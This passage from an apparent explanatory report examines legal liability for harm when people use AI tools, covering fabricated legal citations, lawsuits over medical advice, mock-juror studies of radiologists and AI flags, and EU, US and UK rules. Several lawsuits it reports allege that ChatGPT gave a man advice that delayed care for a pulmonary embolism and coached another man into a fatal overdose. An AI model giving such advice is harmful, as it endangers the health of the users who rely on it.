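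A tool's good reputation does not remove the duty to check its output. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer in California prepared an outline with specialist legal research products and Google's Gemini, then sent it to colleagues at another firm. Nobody checked the citations. About nine of the 27 in the resulting brief were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. A retired judge overseeing the dispute found the brief persuasive until he tried to look up the cases. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

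This duty is stricter than the Hand formula. Suppose that checking a citation costs $5 and a false one causes $5,000 of harm. Under the formula, checking is worthwhile only if the tool invents more than one citation in 1,000. If a better tool invented one in 10,000, these courts would still require lawyers to check, even though the formula would not. Lawyers owe the duty to the court as well as to the client, and other lawyers and judges may rely on what they file.

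These rulings also concern professional discipline, so nobody had to prove that the false citations caused a loss. In *Mata* they probably caused none, because the judge dismissed the passenger's claim as filed too late. A client who sued a lawyer for negligence would have to show that proper research would have led to a better result.

### What older software cases suggest about medicine

A doctor can rarely check a diagnosis as conclusively as a lawyer can check a case citation. Courts are only beginning to see claims about medical AI, so the closest guidance for doctors comes from disputes over ordinary software.

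Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reviewed more than 800 US tort cases involving software, both in medicine and elsewhere. Few concerned AI. The cases about injured patients fell into three groups:

- **Software that manages care.** Patients blamed hospitals or developers for defects in systems that handle things such as drug orders.
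- **Software that advises doctors.** Patients sued doctors over decisions made with its help, and courts applied the usual malpractice question of what a reasonable doctor would have done.
- **Software inside devices.** Patients claimed that equipment such as a surgical robot had malfunctioned, but often struggled to identify the defect.

*Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2010) shows the difficulty of proving that a device was defective. A surgical robot displayed error messages during a prostate operation, and the surgeons finished without it. The patient blamed the robot for his later injuries but had no expert evidence of a defect, and a federal appeals court upheld judgment for the maker. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* did better with a far more complex system because they had experts and data from the car, and because the defects they alleged did not require them to reconstruct what the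 software had computed.

The older cases are a less certain guide to advice from a language model. A conventional program that checks drug doses applies rules that an expert can inspect, so a court can ask whether the doctor should have noticed that a rule did not fit the patient. An opaque system may have no rule to inspect, so the court would have to rely more on error rates and on what the doctor could see at the time.

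### Claims that no court has decided

#### Medical advice from ChatGPT

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court. ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters report, describes his allegations. Winters says he told ChatGPT about recurrent dizzy spells in 2025, and it recommended that he stay at home and limit his movement. When he later asked about tenderness in his groin, it allegedly replied that the cause was probably not dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. His doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused it.

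The lawsuit also claims that ChatGPT at first advised Winters to consult a medical professional but eventually stopped. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT is not a doctor and nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. The company says that treating chatbots as the only explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger problem.

If the case reaches trial, the transcripts should make ChatGPT's advice fairly easy to establish. Causation looks harder to prove. The answer about the groin came only a day before Winters went to hospital, so he would have to show that treatment a day earlier would have made a difference. The advice to stay still covers a longer period and may have contributed to the clot, but he would have to show that he would otherwise have moved more or seen a doctor. Testing how a safer version would have answered may also be difficult, because OpenAI retired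 the model involved, GPT-4o, in February 2026.

Winters also argues that ChatGPT was practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. A court that accepted this argument might be more willing to compare the chatbot with a competent clinician than with other chatbots. Winters wants damages and a court order requiring ChatGPT to end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help. He also wants OpenAI to pause the release of a specialised health product until outside auditors have checked its safety.

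In another suit, filed in May 2026, the parents of a man who died of an accidental overdose allege that ChatGPT coached him to take a dangerous combination of substances.

#### An algorithm that predicts how long patients need care

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* began in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023 and was still in litigation in late September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) by Potter, a prominent critic of health insurers. Lokken, who was 91, had broken his leg and ankle. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

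The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, an algorithm that compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care they will need. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions. But Potter reports that internal documents from the subsidiary that built the tool set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If this is right, employees had a strong reason to follow the prediction even when they thought it was wrong for a particular patient, and a study of their trust in the tool would not reveal that reason.

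The complaint alleges that about 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. Patients with the strongest cases may also have been the most likely to appeal. The widely repeated claim that the algorithm is wrong 90 per cent of the time therefore has little support.

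A high reversal rate also does not show that the algorithm was worse than the usual process, because reversals on appeal are common across private Medicare plans. Potter reports that these plans refused 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023, that patients appealed about 12 per cent of the refusals, and that more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. The high rate does suggest that many patients who never appealed might have won.

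The case against UnitedHealth will probably not settle what care an insurer must take when it uses an algorithm. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived, partly because UnitedHealth had stated in its own documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise about who would decide, not on whether the algorithm was accurate.

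### Why reported cases are a skewed sample

Most disputes settle before any court decides them, and the ones that don't are unusual. Priest and Klein gave the standard explanation in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Both sides save money by settling, so a trial becomes likely only if they disagree strongly about who will win. In a simplified form:

trial is likely if (claimant's estimate of winning − defendant's estimate of the claimant winning) × damages > combined cost of a trial

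If $1 million is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides $200,000 in total, they can both expect to do better by settling unless the claimant's estimate of the chance of winning exceeds the defendant's by more than 20 percentage points. An obviously careless defendant will usually pay, and a claimant with an obviously weak case will usually give up or accept little. The cases that reach trial are mostly close ones, so the share that claimants win is almost no evidence of how often users or makers of AI are careless.

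Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement before the *Benavides* trial, according to Electrek (2026). If Tesla had expected a loss to cost $243 million, and had cared only about the money in this case, refusing would have made sense only if it thought its chance of losing was below about 25 per cent. But Tesla probably did not expect so large an award, and it faced dozens of similar claims that a settlement might have encouraged. Companies with many such cases may fight the ones they think will set a good precedent and settle the others, often on confidential terms.

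The cost of suing also keeps small losses out of court. Moffatt could pursue C$650 because the tribunal charged only C$125 in fees and did not require a lawyer. False citations are overrepresented in court decisions because opponents have a strong incentive to look them up and a court can punish the lawyer without proof of loss.

All of these disputes involve people who allegedly relied too much on a machine. Harm from ignoring good advice is harder to see, because a patient may never learn that the software flagged a bleed and the radiologist dismissed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients are harmed because a doctor followed wrong advice and 300 because a doctor overrode correct advice. If 10 per cent of the first group sue but only 1 per cent of the second, courts will see ten claims about over-reliance and three about under-reliance, although under-reliance harmed three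 times as many people.

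## How mock jurors judge people who used AI

Few patients sue over good advice that a doctor ignored, so researchers have made up such cases and asked members of the public to act as jurors. Each participant reads a short description of an injury (a vignette) and says whether the doctor took reasonable care. The researchers change one fact, such as whether an AI had flagged the problem, and randomly assign each participant a version. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the changed fact is the reason. Court records can't provide that comparison because the same claim isn't tried both with and without the AI.

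### Accepting or rejecting a treatment recommendation

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested Price and colleagues' view that doctors are legally safest when they give the usual treatment, whatever an AI recommends. In the vignette, a doctor chooses a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system that the hospital routinely uses recommends either the standard dose or one five times as high. The doctor accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores meant more reasonable.

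*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* repeated the experiment three years later and added two German groups. German courts usually appoint their own medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case, so the German doctors stood in for those experts.

| AI recommended | Doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
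|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High dose | High dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | High dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The first and third rows differ, so jurors cared about more than whether a doctor gave the usual treatment. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice scored lower than one who gave five times that dose on its advice. In the later groups, those two doctors scored about the same. On average across the 2020 rows, following the AI raised a doctor's score by 1.22 points and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. Accepting a recommendation therefore gave doctors some protection, much as Albright suggests it did for judges in Kentucky.

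Tobia and colleagues predicted that the advantage of accepting AI advice would grow as AI became more common. Among US adults, it instead fell from 1.22 points to 0.42, though differences between the two samples may explain part of the fall. German adults gave more weight to the standard dose than to the AI's advice.

These ratings cannot be converted into verdicts, because nobody knows how low a rating has to be before a juror would find the doctor negligent. Nearly all the averages are above the midpoint of 4.

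### Missing what the AI had flagged

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes a 2025 experiment in which Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues instead asked US adults to answer yes or no to whether a radiologist had met the duty of care. In the experiment, 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 read about one who had missed lung cancer. The table shows the percentage who said no, and so sided with the patient.

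| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A correct AI flag raised the share of mock jurors who judged against the radiologist by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, it did not clearly help the radiologist. Bernstein suggests, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. This would explain why learning the AI's error rates made participants more lenient about the bleed. The smaller effects of the error rates in the lung-cancer case could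 be due to chance, since each group had only about 136 people.

It is less clear that the error rates should have excused the radiologist. In the earlier Hand formula example, a second look was worth its cost even though only one flag in twelve was correct. A flag that is right half the time is a much stronger reason to look again. Participants who had imagined a nearly perfect machine were right to think less of it, but the flag they read about was still a serious warning.

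The 1 per cent figure is also easy to misread. If one scan in ten shows a bleed, software that catches 90 per cent of bleeds will be wrong in about 1 per cent of its all-clears. If one scan in a hundred shows a bleed, software that clears every scan will have about the same error rate. A miss by the first program suggests that the bleed was hard to see, but a miss by the second does not, because it would have cleared the scan anyway.

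### Reading the scan twice

In 2026 the same team tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient with stroke symptoms whose brain bleed an AI had correctly flagged. The radiologist reported no bleed, and the patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse. The radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, in one version, and read it first without the AI and then again with it in the other.

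When the radiologist read the images once, 106 of 142 participants (75 per cent) found that the radiologist had not met the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53 per cent) when the radiologist read them twice. In the earlier experiment, the figure for a radiologist without AI was 56 per cent, so reading twice may remove most of the extra blame for overriding a correct flag. Nobody knows whether it would also help when the AI misses the abnormality, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

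AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports one explanation, that a single reading looks like passive deference to the machine. That fits poorly, since the radiologist overrode the machine in both versions. Perhaps two readings look like more effort. The experiment changed both the number of readings and whether the first came before the AI's result, so it can't show which mattered.

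Two readings take longer than one. Their benefit to patients is uncertain because, in Guo and colleagues' re-analysis, answering first did not help people choose better when to rely on the AI.

### Hindsight

Participants in these experiments knew the flag was correct, but the radiologist in the vignette didn't, and had probably already seen many false ones. People who know how something turned out tend to judge that outcome as having been more likely than people who don't know, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found this bias both when comparing different people and when comparing the same people's judgments at different times.

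Hindsight bias can be large in radiology. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, describes a study of old mammograms from patients who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers found signs of cancer in 41 per cent of the cases when they did not know the later findings, and in 75 per cent when they did. Brady warns that expert witnesses often have the same bias. A Wisconsin appeals court held that a radiologist can use proper care and still miss something that seems obvious in retrospect.

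In a large trial, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays from five English NHS trusts that all used the same AI. Experts reviewed most of the X-rays on which the AI and the written report disagreed about any finding. In that group, the AI had flagged 7,089 possible nodules, and 5,783 of those flags (82 per cent) counted as false. The percentage of false flags among all its nodule flags would be lower, because this group leaves out the X-rays on which the AI and the report fully agreed.

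Doctors diagnosed 558 lung cancers among the trial's patients. In 53 of these cases, the AI had marked the X-ray as abnormal but the person reporting it had called it normal. These patients were diagnosed after a median of 106 days, compared with 38 days when both had found something abnormal. Any of the 53 cases could lead to a lawsuit like the one in the lung-cancer vignette, in which 79 per cent of participants sided with the patient. Woznitza and colleagues had not finished analysing the cases, but they knew of only a few in which the reporter had definitely made an error. In some of the 53, the AI may have flagged something other than the cancer.

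In the mock-juror experiments, everyone who judged an override was told how it turned out. The results therefore can't show how much of the 73 or 79 per cent comes from hindsight and how much from a belief that doctors should heed flags.

### The legally safest choice and the most accurate one

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree, that either mistake would harm the patient equally, and that patients are equally likely to sue over both. Suppose also that the brain-bleed results apply, so that the doctor has a 73 per cent chance of losing after overriding correct advice and a 50 per cent chance after following wrong advice. Let q be the chance that the AI is right:

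legal risk of overriding = q × 73%

legal risk of following = (1 − q) × 50%

Overriding is legally safer if q is below about 41 per cent. A doctor who wanted only to be right as often as possible would override whenever q was below 50 per cent, so the two aims conflict only when q is between about 41 and 50 per cent. The radiologist in the earlier decision-theory example would face no conflict, because the software was right in 20 per cent of disagreements when the radiologist was confident and in 90 per cent of the others.

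Flags create a bigger conflict, because a patient who has an unnecessary follow-up scan is much less likely to sue than one whose bleed was missed. Suppose that software flags 100 scans that look clean to the radiologist, and that 4 of them really show a bleed:

| | Dismiss all 100 flags | Follow up all 100 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 96 | 4 |
| Missed bleeds | 4 | 0 |
| Needless follow-ups | 0 | 96 |
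| Findings of breach, if every injured patient sues | about 3 | 0 |

Dismissing the flags gives far more right decisions than following them up. It is also better for patients as a group unless a missed bleed is more than 24 times as bad as a needless follow-up (96 ÷ 4). A missed bleed may well be that bad, since it can kill. But if only one of the 100 scans showed a bleed, missing it would have to be more than 99 times as bad to justify following up every flag. A doctor who cared only about legal risk would follow up every flag in either case, without needing to make this comparison.

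The penalty for overriding an AI is a small part of this incentive. If every injured patient sued, four missed bleeds would lead to about 2.3 findings of breach if no AI was used, 2.9 if an AI had flagged the scans, and 2.1 if the radiologist had read each scan twice. In all three cases, the doctor would be legally safer following up. According to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*, payments in recent radiology cases averaged about $344,000. The flag may have a larger effect by pointing the doctor, and later the patient's lawyer, to the scan that might show a bleed.

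In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says that defensive medicine subjects patients to anxiety, discomfort and extra tests, and makes healthcare more expensive for everyone.

There is a little direct evidence that radiologists behave this way. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, and in three of them they also saw results that supposedly came from an AI. Those results were wrongly "abnormal" for eight X-rays without cancer. The radiologists recommended a follow-up scan for 51.4 per cent of these X-rays without the AI, 80.5 per cent when they believed the hospital would delete the AI's result, and 86.0 per cent when they believed it would stay in the patient's file. The difference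 between the last two figures was statistically significant but amounts to only about 2 of 40 readings. The radiologists knew that nobody could sue them, so fear of a lawsuit might have more effect in a clinic.

Expecting the AI's result to stay on file may also have made the radiologists more likely to accept wrong all-clears. They missed 33.0 per cent of the cancers that the AI had called normal when they expected this, and 26.7 per cent when they did not, though the difference could be due to chance. Accepting an all-clear for legal protection would be a mistake if jurors judge as the 2025 participants did, because the radiologist in that study had no clear protection when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

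A hospital could reduce defensive follow-ups by deleting the AI's results, but it would risk an inference like the one in *Keefe* if it had a duty to keep them. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions already store AI findings permanently with the images. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, doctors also feared legal trouble if their assessment of a psychiatric patient differed from an AI's recommendation.

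### From vignettes to real trials

Participants in the 2026 study read that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use, but no witness told them what that involves. At a real trial, the patient's expert might argue that a flag with a 50 per cent chance of being right required urgent action, and the radiologist's expert might show how faint the bleed was. Experts may also be more lenient than the public. The German doctors rated the treatment decisions about 0.7 points higher than US adults did, though these doctors came from academic hospitals and may differ from the experts courts appoint.

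The participants also never discussed the case with each other. Discussion might correct hindsight bias, but it could also magnify the effect of a flag. If twelve jurors vote independently and each has a 56.3 per cent chance of siding with the patient, at least seven will do so 56 per cent of the time. That rises to 92 per cent if each juror's chance is 72.9 per cent. If the initial majority always prevailed, a 17-point difference between jurors would become a 36-point difference between juries.

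Every doctor in these vignettes made a choice that harmed a patient, and participants had little reason to doubt that a better choice was possible. Real jurors often hear evidence about whether the abnormality was visible and whether earlier treatment would have helped. Even without an AI, 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient, but this figure is a poor forecast of how often patients win in court. The differences between versions are more informative because these simplifications affect every version.

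A judge's instructions might reduce those differences. Berz argues that a doctor is not obliged to follow an AI just because it is more accurate on average, but no experiment has included this point in its instructions to participants. In England, a judge would normally decide such a claim without a jury.

The vignettes about doctors also offered only one person to blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US participants to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI, such as a harmful weight-loss plan, among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36 per cent gave some of the blame to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked for a new division. In 27 to 73 per cent of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on the counting method, some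 of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim instead of the company. A juror who blames the software for a missed bleed might therefore come to blame the radiologist more than the hospital or the maker, though none of the four scenarios involved a doctor.

Nguyen and colleagues also told some participants about legal rules with fault thresholds, at which a small change in fault could greatly change what the victim received. Few participants moved their answers across a threshold.

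These experiments could influence doctors and hospitals even if the results predict trials badly. In settlement talks, both sides bargain based on what they think a jury would do. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the 2026 study, told Penn State that such findings can help a hospital decide whether to buy an AI product, how its doctors should use it and whether to settle a claim.

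## Statutes and regulators that change the negligence test

A claim that would fail under the usual rules of negligence can succeed if a statute changes what the claimant has to prove. The EU has done this for defective products, including software. Other rules remove a defence, define how safe the machine must be, or require someone to check its output.

### Proving a defect in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it easier for people injured by opaque systems to claim against the makers. It replaces a 1985 product liability directive for products placed on the market or first used after 8 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the old rules.

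The new directive defines "product" to include software, so the bleed software counts whether it comes inside a scanner or separately. According to a recital (an explanatory note at the start of an EU law), it also counts whether it runs on the hospital's computers or over the internet. But information is not a product, so a chatbot's maker might argue that a wrong answer about ibuprofen is only information. The user could reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer.

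The claimant does not have to show carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive helps with the first and last of these. For a patient whose bleed the software missed, the process would be:

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the scan and an expert's opinion that the bleed was easy to see.
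2. If the patient asks, the court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form.
3. The court presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
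4. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
5. If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows that what it presumes is likely.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

The fifth step matters most for opaque systems. One recital's example is a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. But the directive does not define "likely". If it means more probable than not, the presumption adds little in Ireland, where courts already decide civil claims on that basis. It would help claimants more in Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true.

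Mondaq's *Defective by Design* calls the right to disclosure the directive's most significant innovation, but a court can order a maker to hand over only the evidence it has. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so a maker might lawfully delete the logs before the person sues.

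The directive also changes how much a maker pays when someone else was at fault. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed 33 per cent of the compensation because the driver was also to blame. Under the directive, the maker owes the injured person the full amount and must then try to recover part of it from the other party. A patient could claim full compensation from the software's maker even if the radiologist should have caught the mistake. The chatbot user who took ibuprofen is in a weaker position, because a court can still reduce damages for the injured person's own fault.

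Under the directive, a maker cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person. US law can be more favourable to makers. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful death case about a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

European makers keep some protection. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, and in most cases a maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, such as the fare that Moffatt recovered from Air Canada.

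### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The directive does not help a patient who claims that a hospital or radiologist used sound software carelessly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to ease negligence claims. A claimant would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI's output if it had probably influenced that output and the output had led to the damage. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

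The withdrawal probably changed little for people harmed by advice, because the proposal's recitals excluded cases in which an AI only gave advice and a person then made the decision. A patient whose radiologist had accepted an AI's false all-clear, for example, would probably have gained nothing from the proposal. The Commission reasoned that such harm can be traced to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than usual. But it overlooked a problem familiar to experimenters, who cannot tell from a person's final decision alone whether the advice changed it.

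### The EU's duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on a system's output.

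Article 14 does not apply yet. Makers of many high-risk systems would have had to comply from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the deadline because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include triage of emergency patients;
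- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The bleed software would normally fall into the second group.

The same regulation weakened a duty that was already in force. Organisations that supply or deploy AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The EU explained that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

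Once Article 14 applies, breaching it could help an injured person sue the maker. If a court accepts that Article 14 is a safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, the court would presume that the product was defective. A display that made the software's output hard to interpret might then be enough to establish a defect, even if nobody could explain the output itself.

### The FDA's test for decision-support software

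A 2016 US law determines which decision-support software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device. Software that analyses medical images for a medical purpose is always a device, so the bleed software would be one. The law excludes some software that uses other kinds of information to advise health professionals, such as a program that compares a patient's records with treatment guidelines.

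To qualify, the software must meet four criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the fourth, which requires that the software be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA explains how it applies these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2022. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a revised version on 29 January, according to Chen's *FDA Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guide* (2026).

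The FDA's 2022 guidance treated automation bias as a reason to regulate software that gave a single recommendation or supported urgent decisions. The agency has now relaxed its position on single recommendations. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, it will not enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. National Law Review points out that the updated guidance does not explain how the FDA will decide whether only one option is appropriate.

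Urgency still matters, but Jones Day's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) notes that it is now a factor under the fourth criterion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the same change for automation bias. Placing both there makes sense because a doctor with two minutes to act may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation, however clearly the software presents it.

The evidence for preferring lists to single recommendations was never strong. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice more often when it came as a ranked list than as a single diagnosis.

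The guidance can influence a negligence claim, although it does not set the standard of care. A maker that wants to avoid device regulation has to present its product as giving advice that doctors will review for themselves. A patient's lawyer could use that description against a doctor who did not review the advice.

FDA regulation can also block claims against makers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the agency's full approval of a device prevents most state-law claims that the device should have been safer. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route for products similar to existing ones, and their makers can usually still be sued for negligence.

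### State rules for clinicians

US states have tended to place the duty to check AI output on clinicians. Dan Silverboard, a health lawyer interviewed in *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?* (Shryock, 2026), says several states make medical professionals ultimately responsible for accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendations, either by statute or through their medical boards. In Texas, providers who use AI to record consultations must verify that the record is accurate.

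Silverboard advises doctors to note whether they used AI, whether they followed its recommendation, and why. He adds that many vendors' contracts broadly disclaim liability and require a doctor to sign off, though a vendor might still be liable if, for example, it trained its system on false data.

### Whether oversight rules give users what they need

A person can have the authority to override a system but lack the information to do it well. This table compares what a user needs with what the two main sets of rules provide. The FDA column covers software outside the agency's device rules and draws on a summary by CITI Program, a training provider.

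| What the user needs | EU AI Act | FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The system's average accuracy | Instructions must state it | Users should see validation results |
| Its accuracy for this kind of patient | Instructions must state it where appropriate | Users should learn of known limitations |
| Signs that this output may be wrong | Users must be able to interpret the output and detect anomalies | Users should learn of missing inputs |
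| Later news of whether the output was right | No duty to tell the individual user | No such recommendation |

Users cannot tell from a system's average accuracy which outputs to doubt. Unlike a reminder about automation bias, a notice that a recent blood test is missing from the record would give a doctor a specific reason to doubt a recommendation.

The lack of feedback is a more serious gap. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, an assistant's record made no detectable difference to students who never learned which answers were right. The AI Act requires makers to monitor their systems after sale and organisations that use them to report serious problems, but neither has to tell a radiologist which of the system's flags later tests confirmed. A hospital could do so voluntarily, and this might improve decisions more than another on-screen warning would.

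Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, so a maker could comply with it even if users rejected half of the system's correct advice.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be making this kind of argument about its chatbot.

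Under AB 316, defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or blame another person or company. A maker barred from arguing that the AI acted by itself might therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. If only the general kind of harm must be foreseeable, as Choi and Geistfeld think, that argument will often fail too, so AB 316 may decide few cases.

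If judges explain AB 316 to jurors, the jurors could shift some of the blame from a hospital's software to the doctor, much as participants in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment shifted blame to users and victims. The law does not favour that result, since it applies to makers and users alike.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads become safer overall. Regulators will use these principles to decide which vehicles to authorise. Much of the Act depends on further regulations, which the government planned to complete by the second half of 2027.

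The standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all drivers cause 100 crashes over some distance, that careful and competent drivers would cause 40 over the same distance, and that a self-driving car would cause 60. Replacing the drivers with the car would prevent 40 crashes, but the car would not meet the standard. A strict standard can therefore delay a system that would already reduce harm.

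The Act deals with automation complacency by changing what people have to do. A car counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody needs to watch it or the road to intervene immediately. Tesla's Autopilot in *Benavides* and Uber's test car in Tempe would both have failed this test, because each relied on a person to keep watching. While a car that passes the test drives itself, the person in charge is immune from most prosecutions for how it drives, but must take over when the car gives proper notice.

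The Act also restricts marketing that could confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. In *Benavides*, McGee believed that Autopilot would avoid crashes. Such a rule could correct that kind of belief more directly than a reminder to pay attention.

Under an earlier Act, from 2018, people injured by a self-driving car do not have to prove negligence. The vehicle's insurer compensates them and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the maker. Any dispute over opaque software is between companies that can afford experts, and the injured person does not have to wait for the result.

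### A proposed shield for doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants more protection for doctors. In October 2026 it announced a framework that divides responsibility between physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can require one party to cover another's legal losses.

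In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the group also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors by products they had made compulsory.

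The AMA's argument is strongest for errors that a doctor cannot discover. An AI might misjudge how urgently a patient needs care before the doctor has seen the case, or recommend a plausible treatment based on an outdated diagnosis. If the hospital requires the tool and the doctor cannot check its inputs, suing the doctor does little to prevent the next error.

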